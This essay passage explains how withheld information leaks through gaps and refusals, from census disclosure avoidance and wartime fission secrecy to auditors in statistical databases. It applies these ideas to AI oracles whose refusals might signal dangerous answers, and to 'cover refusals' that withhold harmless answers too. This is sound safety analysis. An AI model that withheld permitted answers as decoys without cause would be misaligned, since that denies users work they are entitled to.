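For decades, the Bureau has mostly used other methods for its statistics about people. According to PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census*, the Bureau left out certain tables for areas with few people or households in 1970 and 1980, and from 1990 it also swapped the locations of some households with those of similar households nearby. In the 2010 data, for example, it swapped a white couple living on Liberty Island, New York, with an Asian household.

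The Census Bureau had become worried that more powerful computers and more data from other sources were making it easier to identify people. For the 2020 census, it added random noise to many of its figures, making them slightly too high or too low. The method followed differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much any one person's data can affect what an agency publishes.

Adding noise to a table leaves a figure in every cell, so no gaps mark out the sensitive ones, and a reader who subtracts the other figures from the total gets only an approximate answer. The disadvantage is that the harmless figures are approximate too, so the reader can't take any particular figure as exact. The Bureau isn't deceiving anyone, since it announces that it adds noise.

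In June 2026 the Bureau's parent department, the Department of Commerce, banned this method for new statistics. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), makes coarsening (publishing less detail) the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer* gives the examples of rounding figures, combining small areas and reporting ranges instead of exact counts.

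In the table above, the agency could combine North and East into one area, with sales of 55 for bakeries, 35 for sawmills and 55 for garages. The table would then have six detailed figures instead of the five that survived suppression, all of them exact, and no Ds. Nobody could tell that North's sawmill figure was the one that needed protection. But if the agency had published East's figures elsewhere, a reader could subtract them and recover the 15 for North's sawmill. Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who advised the Bureau on differential privacy, said in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* that suppression and coarsening "can often be reverse engineered and undone", which was much of the reason for developing differential privacy.

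The official reason for the change is concern that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department spokesperson went further, saying that "indiscriminate" use of noise had undermined confidence in the figures, but did not respond when NPR asked for examples. In the same report, John Abowd, a former chief scientist at the Bureau, said that coarsening was "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically".

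How much data the public will lose is still in dispute. Bureau officials discussed the order at a statistics conference in Boston in August. Talking Points Memo, relying on audience members' notes, reported that officials had confirmed that entire data sets would disappear. But *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart 2026), an account of the same session, reported that the Bureau was not discontinuing any data products. Both could be true if a product survives with many of its tables missing. The Bureau acknowledges that its new methods can reduce the amount and detail of the data it publishes, especially for small areas and groups.

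The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order for delaying the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, which governments and businesses use for planning. The results came out at the end of October, six weeks later than usual, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*. The Bureau expects to finish moving the survey to the new methods by 2029. Most of its economic indicators already rely on suppression, so those won't change.

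### Uniform gaps, extra gaps and whole documents

Making every gap the same size stops only the content leaks that come from size. A standard bar hides the length of a name but leaves the rest of the sentence in place. If readers can see that somebody met the police in secret on Tuesday, they know that the name is worth finding. On a map, identical square blurs would hide the outlines of the bases but still mark where each one is. In a table, every suppressed cell already shows the same D, yet a reader can still work out a missing figure by subtracting the published ones from the total.

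Removing harmless material as well is more effective against content leaks, because it leaves the reader with more unknowns. The three extra Ds do this for the sawmill, and removing a whole line does it for a name, unless the other words are easy to guess. Its effect on location leaks depends on how easily the reader can check each gap. If Yandex had also blurred 300 farms and car parks, the chance that any given blur hid something military would have fallen from close to 100% to about 50%. But Korda could have looked up each blur on Google Earth and crossed off most of the farms. The decoys would have delayed him somewhat, and everyone else would have lost 300 clear pictures. Cover refusals should work better for an oracle whose users can check a refused question only by running an expensive experiment.

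If the agency withholds the whole document, the reader can't measure any gaps or study the words around them. This stops the content leak and hides which passage was sensitive, but it also withholds every harmless page. The reader still learns that something in the document was worth withholding, which is a less precise location leak.

An agency can avoid even that by using a rule for withholding that doesn't depend on the secret. The Census Bureau left out tables for thinly populated areas in 1970 and 1980. Readers could infer from a missing table that few people lived there, which they could have learned from the population count. The policy was simulatable to anyone who knew the threshold, and they couldn't tell from an omission whether anybody in the area had an unusual income or family. But small places went without tables whether or not their figures would have exposed anyone. Beth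 Jarosz, vice president of the Association of Public Data Users, fears a similar result from the new order. She told NPR that some counties have only a couple of hundred people, and that the Bureau might no longer be able to publish data for them.

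## Whether people notice what is left unsaid

A gap reveals nothing until somebody notices it and works out why it is there. Matt Korda found the blurred bases on Yandex Maps because he was looking for them, but most people would scroll past the blurs. How much an oracle's refusals give away therefore depends partly on who is asking. In the most famous case, during the Second World War, a Soviet lieutenant noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Economists have since tested in the laboratory whether ordinary people are as alert.

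### How the physicists went quiet

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and if each split releases enough new neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction follows, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about chain reactions for years before anyone discovered fission. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he proposed in 1935 that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

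News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the subject quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" At about the same time, a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Paris about the French physicist Frédéric Joliot, which read "JOLIOT'S EXPERIMENTS SECRET". The secrecy left Szilard in little doubt that the experiments were on fission. Joliot's group did take up fission, but only in late January. It is unclear what the telegram was about, so it was poor evidence for Szilard's conclusion, though the conclusion was right.

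By mid-March, Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had found that fission releases neutrons. They sent their papers to the Physical Review, then asked the journal to delay printing them. On 31 March a friend of Szilard's, Victor Weisskopf, cabled Paris to ask Joliot's group to delay publication too. Under the plan, authors would still submit papers, to establish who had discovered what first, but journals would hold them back while laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts. Prominent British physicists agreed to support it. Joliot refused, partly because his group doubted everyone would keep to the pact, and partly because an American press release had wrongly suggested that the main result was already out. On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and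 official research began in both countries.

The Americans tried again in 1940, at first one paper at a time. Szilard held back his own calculations for a reactor and persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists, who hadn't seen the connection with bombs, published the first step towards making it, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee, which passed the harmless ones and withheld the rest. Weart dates Breit's initiative to around the beginning of June, but *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's 1945 account of the bomb project for the US government, puts it in April. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original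 dates. In 1946 the Physical Review printed many of them, including those on the discovery of plutonium, according to APS News (2024).

The silence kept at least one valuable answer from the Germans. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In New York in 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed hardly any. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually persuaded him. German scientists measured carbon later that year, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war, though nobody can test that.

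TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, and noted that the Physical Review had shrunk from two issues a month to one. TIME's readers therefore didn't have to infer the censorship from missing papers. Smyth says the main purpose was to control papers on uranium, which the announcement's broad scope partly hid. But the same report mentioned that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, which narrowed down what the censors might be hiding.

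### A lieutenant reads the journals

Georgy Flyorov was unusually well placed to notice. He had worked in Leningrad under Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, and in 1940 he, Kurchatov and two colleagues submitted a plan for using uranium chain reactions. The same year, he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. After the German invasion, he joined the armed forces and trained as a bomber engineer, while Soviet work on uranium stalled.

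In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov came across recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from them, according to Scientific Russia's anniversary article *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and that their governments had classified the work. He wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union resume its nuclear research and build a bomb.

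He and his colleagues may also have noticed that his own discovery drew no reply. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books quotes a book by Herbert York, an American weapons scientist. In it, Kurchatov's biographer Igor Golovin says the lack of an American response was one of the foundations of the Soviet belief that the Americans were developing a bomb. The blog also points out that Stalin's nonaggression pact with Hitler, signed in August 1939, gave Americans a good reason not to discuss uranium with Soviet physicists even if they had nothing to hide.

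Flyorov didn't get the idea of a bomb from the journals. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he argued for restarting the research in a seminar he gave in Kazan during his military training, and in 1942 he sent Kurchatov a letter with pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. Kurchatov didn't answer, so Flyorov wrote to Stalin, warning that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work at home. The museum doesn't mention the journals in this account, and says it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter.

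He already thought a bomb was possible and wanted his country to work on one. He learned from the missing papers that other people thought so too, and that they had got far enough to hide their work. An oracle's refusal could encourage a discouraged researcher in the same way.

### Silence or spies

Spies' reports are more likely to have started the Soviet bomb program than the gap Flyorov noticed in a library's journals. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, write that Soviet intelligence learned of large British and American efforts shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, and that these reports led the Kremlin to take more interest in its own nuclear scientists. If that dating is right, Moscow had heard about the Western work before Flyorov looked at the journals. Merkulov (1944), in *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, a report from one security chief to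 another, refers to further information from agents in 1942 and 1943 about the start of the American project.

A middle view, given in the introduction to a wartime letter by Kurchatov in the Wilson Center's archive, is that both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports prompted Stalin to start a small program in late 1942 or early 1943. Flyorov was one of those scientists, though others had been interested in uranium for years. Weart suggests that the French paper of April 1939, which Szilard had tried to stop, may have led Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences about it.

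In Scientific Russia's account, the one most favorable to Flyorov, intelligence still had the deciding role, since the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943 as intelligence confirmed the Western work. Golovin's claim is about what convinced people, which is hard to check decades later. Stalin couldn't learn from the missing fission papers how large the American project was or which methods looked promising, but an agent inside the project might have been able to tell him. The missing papers probably helped to convince Flyorov and may have made his colleagues readier to believe the spies, but without the spies his letters might not have persuaded the authorities.

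After the war, Soviet readers were studying what the Americans left out. Smyth's account first appeared with a sentence saying that the by-products of fission had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford from working. The Americans removed it from a later edition, and anyone who compared the two editions would have seen that they regretted publishing it. The sentence appeared word for word in the Russian translation. Nuclear Secrecy, a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein, quotes the conclusion of an American analyst, Arnold Kramish, that at least one Soviet technical expert had gone through the report in great detail.

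### Why silence ought to sound like bad news

Flyorov's reasoning has a counterpart in economics. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published arguments that a buyer should assume the worst about a seller who keeps quiet. Suppose a sender holds a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender can show it or stay silent, but can't lie about it. A receiver then guesses the number and earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more when the guess is high.

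If every sender stayed silent, the receiver would do best to guess the average, 3. But a sender with a 5 would rather show it than have the receiver guess 3, and so would a sender with a 4. Once they have shown their numbers, silence can only mean 1, 2 or 3, so the receiver lowers the guess to 2. The argument then repeats:

| Senders still silent | Receiver's best guess | Senders who now do better by showing |
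|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Economists call this unraveling. In the end every sender except the one with a 1 shows the number, and silence reveals the 1 as clearly as showing it would. This happens without a law requiring disclosure. In practice a seller might also keep quiet because proving a claim is expensive, and silence would then reveal less about the product.

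The argument also depends on the receiver being sure that the sender has a number to show. In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, pointed out that a company's manager may have no news, and usually can't prove it. Suppose that five of ten senders never see their numbers, which average 3, and the other five hold the numbers 1 to 5. If the senders with 1 and 2 stay silent along with the five who have nothing to show, the seven hidden numbers add up to 18, so the receiver's best guess for each is about 2.6. The sender with a 2 therefore does better by staying silent, while the sender with a 3 does better by showing the number. The receiver can't tell which two of the seven silent senders are concealing a number.

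This protection weakens as fewer senders are uninformed. Suppose only five of fifty senders have not seen their numbers, and the other 45 are split evenly among the numbers 1 to 5, with nine holding each. If only the uninformed and the nine senders with a 1 stay silent, nine of the fourteen silent senders are hiding bad news. The best guess after silence is then about 1.7, so a sender with a 2 now prefers to show it.

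Flyorov could not be sure that the Americans were withholding anything, so his situation fit Dye's model rather than Grossman's and Milgrom's. American physicists might have lost interest in fission, found that a chain reaction was impossible, or moved to other war work. He knew the field well enough to find these explanations unlikely. Many physicists had been racing to publish on uranium in 1939, and the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, had been published as recently as June 1940. If fission had been a minor specialty that produced one paper a year, he could have inferred very little from the absence of new papers.

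### What people guess in the laboratory

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory by having people play the game with numbers from 1 to 5. Every sender knew the number, which ruled out Dye's innocent explanation and gave receivers good reason to be suspicious of silence.

Unraveling was only partial. Senders showed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, which is the first step the theory predicts, but they didn't go on to reveal more until only the 1s stayed hidden. This was partly because many receivers weren't skeptical enough and treated hidden numbers as better than they actually were.

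If people with 2s are also hiding, the average hidden number is 1.5, so a receiver can reasonably guess above 1. The receivers' error was to guess higher after silence than the senders' behavior justified. Jin and colleagues asked both sides what they expected, and found that the senders predicted the guesses accurately on average and that those who predicted higher guesses withheld more. A sender with a 2 who expects the receiver to guess 2.5 after silence has no reason to show the number. Receivers' guesses also closely followed their stated beliefs, which suggests that they had misjudged the senders and were not just guessing carelessly.

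Feedback mattered a great deal, since the excess trust appeared among receivers who did not repeatedly learn how their guesses compared with the truth. People can evidently learn to distrust silence, but many don't infer from the rules alone that they should, even in a simple game with only five numbers.

Cinemagoers seem to make a similar mistake. In 2012 Brown, Camerer and Lovallo published a study of American films that distributors had kept from critics until release, usually because they expected bad reviews. These films earned more at the domestic box office than comparable films that critics had seen in advance. They had no such advantage in later DVD sales, when anyone could read the reviews. Distributors choose which films to hide, so some other difference between the films might explain part of the gap. Still, a fair number of people seem to have bought tickets without asking why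 there were no reviews.

The obvious remedy in consumer policy is to make buyers more suspicious when information is missing. A VoxEU column citing the experiment recommends helping customers "to understand the sound of silence". Somebody trying to keep a dangerous recipe secret would want readers to be less suspicious of what is left out.

### From sellers to oracles

An oracle's refusal is easier to notice than a gap in what journals publish. Flyorov had to realize that papers were missing before he could ask why, while an oracle's user has asked a particular question and can see that it hasn't been answered. A receiver in the laboratory likewise knows that there was something to show. The experiment therefore gives some evidence of how well people interpret a refusal they have seen, but it doesn't measure how often they overlook an omission, such as a missing paragraph in an otherwise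 helpful reply.

Sellers and oracles withhold information for different reasons. A seller hides a product's poor quality because buyers would pay less if they knew about it, and wants them to think well of whatever is hidden. An oracle withholds answers to prevent harm, but a poisoner who takes a refusal to mean "this works" will become more interested in the subject.

The difference also matters for unraveling. A seller's silence gives away a bad product because sellers with good products won't stay quiet. An oracle loses no profit if a user wrongly suspects that a harmless answer is dangerous, so its owners can add cover refusals, which withhold some harmless answers too. Without them, a refusal gives away a dangerous answer just as silence gives away a bad product.

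Dye's innocent explanation should become less plausible as oracles improve. When a weak system fails to answer a chemistry question, its users can reasonably assume it doesn't know. They would find this harder to believe of a system that had just solved ten harder problems in the same field, whether it refuses outright or claims ignorance. The stronger system's situation is closer to that of the fifty senders than that of the ten senders.

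Checking refused questions elsewhere could make users either more or less suspicious of refusals. If most of the answers turn out to be harmless, users will learn, correctly, that a refusal means little. If the answers keep turning out to be dangerous, they will learn to look into every refusal. Many users would never learn either if checking takes an expensive experiment.

The laboratory result offers the oracle's owners some reassurance, but less than it first appears to. A seller profits when the average buyer is credulous, but the harm from a location leak may depend on the most perceptive questioner. Suppose only one user in a hundred draws the right conclusion from a refusal, independently of the others. If 500 people see the refusal, the chance that at least one of them does so is over 99%. The people who look hardest for dangerous answers are also not a random sample. Flyorov, for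 example, knew the subject, knew who had been publishing on it, and had a reason to care.

Whether one such person is enough depends on what they can do alone. Flyorov couldn't build a bomb by himself. He needed uranium, laboratories and government backing, and his first letter went unanswered. When a hazard takes that many resources, defenders have some protection even after someone notices the silence, because that person still has to convince others, who may want better evidence than a gap in a journal. A chemist who infers from a refusal that a cheap poison exists, and who has a lab to test it in, doesn't need to convince anyone.

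## A statistical database whose denials gave away the data

Flyorov had to guess why the papers on fission had stopped, but someone querying a database may know why it refused a query, because its designers have often published the rule for refusals. With that rule and a single refusal, the questioner can sometimes calculate the figure the refusal was meant to protect.

A statistical database holds private data about individuals, such as salaries or diagnoses, and answers questions about groups of them, such as a department's total pay or highest salary. A program called an auditor checks each question before the database replies. If the answer, combined with earlier ones, would expose one person's data, the auditor denies the question. Otherwise the database gives the exact answer. Computer scientists call this online query auditing. Offline auditing checks a finished list of questions and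 answers to see whether they have already exposed anyone.

The simplest way to expose a value is by subtraction, as with the sawmill in the sales table. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example that is harder to spot. Restated in terms of patients, suppose that exactly one of Ann, Ben and Dan has a certain disease, exactly one of Ben and Cat has it, and exactly one of Ann and Cat has it. Ann and Ben must then have the same status, since each is the opposite of Cat. They can't both have the disease, because only one person in the first group does. So neither has it, and Cat and Dan do. If the answers had been sums of money, they would not have revealed anyone's amount. The auditor therefore has to consider which values are possible as well as which questions people have asked.

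### Two denials

Suppose a questioner asks for the highest of five salaries and gets the answer 10. This doesn't reveal anyone's salary, because any of the five people could be earning 10. The questioner then asks for the highest of the first four. If one of those four earns 10, the answer is 10 again, and the fifth salary could still be anything up to 10. If none does, the answer is lower, and the fifth person must earn 10.

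An auditor that looks up the true answer denies the second question only when the fifth person is the sole top earner. A questioner who knows this can conclude from a denial that the fifth salary is 10.

The computer scientist Kobbi Nissim gives an example in which a denial exposes everyone. A questioner asks for the sum of three numbers and gets 15, then asks for the largest of the three. It can't be less than 5, or the sum would fall short of 15. If it is more than 5, the answer exposes nobody. For example, if the largest is 7, the numbers could be 7, 7 and 1, or 7, 6 and 2, in any order. But if the largest is exactly 5, all three numbers must be 5. The auditor denies the question only in that case, so the denial reveals all three numbers.

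In both examples the auditor correctly determined that the answer would expose somebody. Its mistake was to let the decision to refuse depend on the true answer. Before the denial, the private figures could have been any set of numbers that fitted the earlier answers. The denial rules out every set for which the auditor would have answered. In both examples, all the remaining sets contain the same secret, so the denial causes a content leak even though it contains no data.

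A questioner can use this method on a whole database. Suppose it holds 8,000 salaries, all different, and the questioner sorts the people at random into groups of four. For each group, the questioner asks for the highest of the four salaries, then the highest of the first three, then the highest of the first two. The database refuses the second question if the fourth person is the top earner, and the third question if the third person is. The questioner stops at the first denial, which shows whose salary the first answer was. This works in about half of the 2,000 groups, so the questioner learns the exact salaries of about 1,000 people.

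Kenthapadi's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, reports that earlier researchers had overlooked what denials reveal, and that an attacker could use some of the auditors they had proposed to expose a large fraction of the people in a database. An offline auditor checks a list of questions that have all received true answers, so it doesn't have to consider denials. Its test becomes unsafe when a designer uses it to decide which questions to deny.

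Shmatikov's slides compare the database's auditor to witnesses who decline to answer on their lawyers' advice, citing their constitutional rights. The examples include Oliver North, on the Iran-Contra arms deal, and David Duncan, a former auditor for Enron. If a witness declined only when the truth was incriminating, each refusal would reveal that it was, just as the database auditor's denials reveal data.

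### Deciding without the answer

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005), which appeared in a journal in 2013 as *Denials leak information*, proposes the remedy. An auditor is simulatable if it decides whether to deny a question using only the past questions, the past answers and the new question, without using the new answer or any other unreleased data. It is called simulatable because somebody without access to the database could write a program, a simulator, that makes the same decisions.

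The questioner has all the information needed to run the simulator, so they could work out whether the auditor will deny a question before asking it. They therefore learn nothing new about the data from a denial. The auditor would make the same decision whichever of the possible data sets was the real one, just as a proper Glomar response is the same whether or not the records exist.

A simulatable auditor's denial depends only on the record of questions and answers, so it reveals nothing new to anyone who has that record, whatever else they know. An answer, however, can reveal more to someone with outside knowledge. For example, someone who knows their own salary can subtract it from any total that includes it.

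A simulatable auditor also needs a rule for deciding which questions to deny, since an auditor that answers every question is perfectly predictable but keeps nothing secret. One sufficient rule is to work out the new answer for every data set that fits the past replies, and deny the question if the answer would expose somebody in any of them. The real data set is always one of these, so the auditor never releases an answer that exposes anybody. Its denials don't single out the real data set either, because it treats them all the same way.

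For sums, an auditor can be simulatable without extra work. Suppose salaries can be any numbers, positive or negative, and the questioner already has the total for three people. The total for the first two would then reveal the third person's salary by subtraction, whatever the salaries are. The auditor can tell this from the names in each question, without looking at anyone's salary. A questioner who can do the same algebra can therefore predict the denial.

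Maxima are harder, because whether an answer does harm depends on what the answer is. Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that a simulatable auditor can still handle them under the classical definition of privacy, which counts a breach only when the questioner can work out a figure exactly. The auditor can't test every possible answer, since there are infinitely many, but it only needs to consider how the new answer could rank against the earlier ones. After the answer of 10 for the five salaries, the highest of the first four could be 10 or lower. Any lower answer would reveal the fifth person's salary, so the auditor denies the question without finding out which case is true.

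This is possible because an answer is defined as harmful if it exposes a figure, and the questioner can check that by arithmetic as easily as the auditor can. An AI oracle, however, might be the only one that can identify which of its answers are dangerous.

### The harmless answers it withholds

The drawback of a simulatable auditor is that it denies questions whose answers would have done no harm. If each of the five people is equally likely to be the sole top earner, releasing the highest of the first four salaries would be harmless 80% of the time, but the auditor has to withhold it every time. The questioner learns nothing from the denial, and the chance that the fifth person earns 10 stays at 20%.

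The loss is greater in the example of the three numbers. Once the auditor has given their sum, it must always deny the largest, because any sum could come from three equal numbers, and the largest would then reveal all three. Three unrelated salaries are hardly ever exactly equal, so the answer would almost never expose anybody. But if the auditor denied it only when they were equal, the denial itself would reveal the salaries.

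The order of questions also matters. If somebody has already asked for the highest of the first four salaries, the auditor must refuse to give the highest of all five, because if the fifth person earns the most, the answer would reveal their salary. The database can release either maximum but not both, depending on which is requested first. A careless or malicious user could therefore block answers that somebody else needed.

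The auditor also has to treat all its users as one person. Otherwise one user could ask for the total pay of three people, another could ask for the total for two of them, and together they could work out the third person's pay. But a user who sees only their own questions and answers can't run the simulator, which needs everyone's. If the auditor denies that user's first question, they can infer that other people have been asking about the same group. They may also learn something about the answers those people got, but only information the auditor had already judged safe to release.

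With yes-or-no data, the strict rule can make a database useless. In the slides, Shmatikov notes that the sum of any group of such values could expose everyone in it. If a questioner asks how many of two patients have a disease and the answer is two, both have it. Any two patients might both have the disease, so the auditor would have to deny the question even if it were the first one asked. The same is true of larger groups, since everyone in them might have it. Shmatikov therefore suggests that the auditor look at the actual values in the database, then shows how such an auditor leaks them through its denials.

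Sums of ordinary figures are easier to protect. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) found that an auditor could protect a large database while denying few questions about sums. This is plausible because a database of 10,000 salaries has 10,000 unknowns and each total supplies only one equation, so people asking about large, varied groups can get many answers before they can work out any one person's salary. But the auditor can never release more than 9,999 totals that users couldn't have calculated from earlier ones, because one more would let them solve for every salary.

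That finding is reassuring for researchers with ordinary questions, but somebody trying to expose a colleague's data can be denied on their second question. It also has little bearing on questions about maxima, where the auditor has to deny some harmless questions.

### Accepting a small risk

The classical definition of privacy is too lenient in some ways. Under it, no breach has occurred if a questioner learns that a salary is between 9.99 and 10, because the exact figure is still unknown. Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore also proposed a definition based on probability. It compares the chance, before any questions and after the replies, that a person's figure lies in some small interval. If the two chances differ too much, the replies have partly compromised that person.

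Suppose salaries are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so that each person has a 10% chance of earning between 40 and 50. If the replies raise that chance to 11% for one person, the owners might decide that no harm has been done. If they raise it to 60%, the questioner has learned a good deal without knowing the exact salary. The definition also counts large falls in probability, since revealing that somebody almost certainly doesn't earn over 90 can be damaging.

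Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that a simulatable auditor can handle questions about sums under this definition. Without using the real answer, the auditor generates many random data sets that fit the past answers and works out the new answer for each. It denies the question if more than a small share of these new answers would shift the probabilities for any one person too far.

Allowing a small share of harmful possibilities makes the auditor more useful. Under the strict rule, a single harmful possibility was enough for a denial, however unlikely it was. Suppose someone asks how many of 20 people have some trait, when each is equally likely to have it or not. The count exposes everyone if all 20 are alike, but the chance of that is about 1 in 500,000. An auditor that can tolerate this risk need not deny the question for that reason.

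In the rare case where the true answer is the harmful one, though, the auditor releases it. It can't look at the answer first and then refuse, because the refusal would expose the same people. The owners have to decide beforehand how often they can accept such a release. They also need a realistic estimate of what the questioner believed at the start, because the auditor measures every shift in belief against it.

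### Keeping track of what each denial reveals

Another approach is to let denials reveal some information and keep track of it. Lu, Vaidya and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, proposed an auditor that calculates everything a questioner can learn from each denial, adds it to what they have learned from the answers, and checks every new question against the total. The method can handle a mixture of sums, maxima, minima and deviations. It treats the whole audit as a series of convex optimization problems, in which any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best one overall.

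Another group of patients shows why an auditor would need such a record. Suppose Gita has a disease and Eve and Finn don't. A questioner asks how many of Eve and Finn have it. An auditor that checks the true answer, zero, denies the question because that answer would expose both patients. It would also deny the question if the answer were two, but not if it were one. The denial therefore reveals that either both Eve and Finn have the disease or neither does, but not which.

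The questioner now asks how many of Eve, Finn and Gita have the disease. The true answer is one. The questioner knows from the earlier denial that Eve and Finn either both have the disease or both don't, so this answer would reveal that Gita has it and the other two don't. An auditor that didn't take its own denial into account would allow the answer, because without the denial any of the three could be the one patient.

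An auditor that takes the first denial into account would treat Eve and Finn as known to be alike. Every possible answer to the second question would then expose everybody, so the auditor would deny it whatever the truth was, and this second denial reveals nothing. The questioner has learned that Eve and Finn are alike, but not anyone's diagnosis. A strictly simulatable auditor would have protected that fact too, but it would have had to refuse the first question even when Eve and Finn were different and the answer was harmless.

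Recording the leak doesn't help if the first denial exposes somebody. When three numbers are known to add up to 15 and each is 5, revealing the largest exposes all three. A denial also exposes them if the auditor issues it only in that case. The auditor therefore has to work out what a denial would reveal before issuing it. To protect the three fives, it must also refuse to reveal the largest number in cases where revealing it would be harmless, or give a false answer.

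## A database that may refuse, lie or say it does not know

The salary auditors protected numbers, but many secrets are statements, such as "this applicant has cancer". A questioner can sometimes deduce such a secret by combining harmless replies. In *Answering queries without revealing secrets* (1983), George Sicherman, Wiebren de Jonge and Reind van de Riet studied when a refusal reveals the secret it is meant to protect. They proved that one criterion for refusing is safe even if the questioner knows which facts the system is protecting.

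Their work began a line of research called controlled query evaluation. A program checks each question, as an auditor does, but in some versions it can lie as well as refuse.

### The list, the log and the censor

In *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert treat a database as a set of statements. The true answer to "Is X true?" is "yes" if those statements imply X, "no" if they imply that X is false, and "I don't know" if they imply neither, perhaps because somebody left a field blank.

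The owner draws up a list of potential secrets, which are statements the questioner must not be able to deduce if they are true. In the paper's example, an employer queries a database about job applicants. The employer must not find out that an applicant has cancer, but the database may say that an applicant doesn't have it. The list can cover every applicant, so reading it doesn't show who is ill.

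The system also keeps a log of what it assumes the questioner knows. The log starts with general knowledge and grows with every "yes" or "no". For each question, the censor, the program that decides how to reply, works out what a "yes" or a "no" would add to the log and whether the log would then imply a potential secret.

Biskup and Weibert assume that the questioner has read the list and knows the censor's rules. This is a sensible precaution because outsiders may work out unpublished rules, as ChatGPT's users did with the blocked names.

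### Refusing when the answer is harmless

Suppose first that the database has no gaps, and the employer asks whether an applicant has cancer. Only a "yes" would reveal a potential secret. As with the salaries, refusing only when the true answer is harmful would give that answer away, so the censor has to refuse when the truth is "no" as well. The policy is then simulatable for anyone who has the list and the log. The disadvantage is that applicants without cancer can't get the database to confirm it, although the owner doesn't object to revealing it.

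In a database with gaps, the censor can hide the "yes" in another way. It can refuse when the true answer is "I don't know" and still tell the truth about healthy applicants. Biskup and Weibert's censor does this:

| Replies that would reveal a secret | Truth is "yes" | Truth is "no" | Truth is "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" and "no" | refuse | refuse | refuse (extra) |
| Only "yes" | refuse | "no" | refuse (extra) |
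| Only "no" | "yes" | refuse | refuse (extra) |
| Neither | "yes" | "no" | "I don't know" |

Four of the seven refusals withhold an answer that would reveal a secret. The three marked "extra" are there so that a refusal doesn't show that the answer would have revealed one.

In the medical example, the database covers AIDS, cancer and influenza, and describes a person as diseased if they have any of the three. AIDS and cancer are on the list of potential secrets. The database records that an applicant has cancer and doesn't have AIDS, but has no information about influenza.

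Suppose the employer asks about AIDS first. Only a "yes" would be harmful, and the truth is "no", so the censor answers "no". The employer then asks whether the applicant is diseased, and the censor answers "yes", which leaves cancer, influenza or both. Next, the employer asks about influenza. A "no" would now prove cancer, so the third row of the table applies and the censor refuses, even though the database holds nothing about influenza that needs hiding. The employer then asks about cancer, and the censor refuses again.

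The employer can't tell whether the database records cancer or has no information about it. The order of the questions also matters, as it did for the salary auditor. If the employer had asked about influenza first, neither "yes" nor "no" would have revealed anything, and the censor would have truthfully answered "I don't know".

### How "I don't know" gives a secret away

If the censor always reports when the database does not have an answer, a refusal shows that it has one. Biskup and Weibert give an abstract example in which this is enough to expose a secret. A medical version might go as follows.

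The database records that an applicant has cancer, and contains the general rule that AIDS is infectious. The employer asks whether the applicant has an infectious disease, and the database truthfully replies that it doesn't know. The employer then asks whether the applicant has AIDS or cancer, and the database answers "yes". This answer is allowed because, by itself, it doesn't prove that the applicant has either disease in particular.

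Now the employer asks about cancer. A "yes" would reveal cancer and a "no" would leave only AIDS, so the top row applies and the censor refuses. Without the extra refusal in that row, the employer could infer from this that the database has a definite answer about cancer. If that answer were "no", the database would imply that the applicant has AIDS, and therefore an infectious disease. But its earlier answer about infectious diseases was "I don't know", so the employer could conclude that the answer about cancer is "yes".

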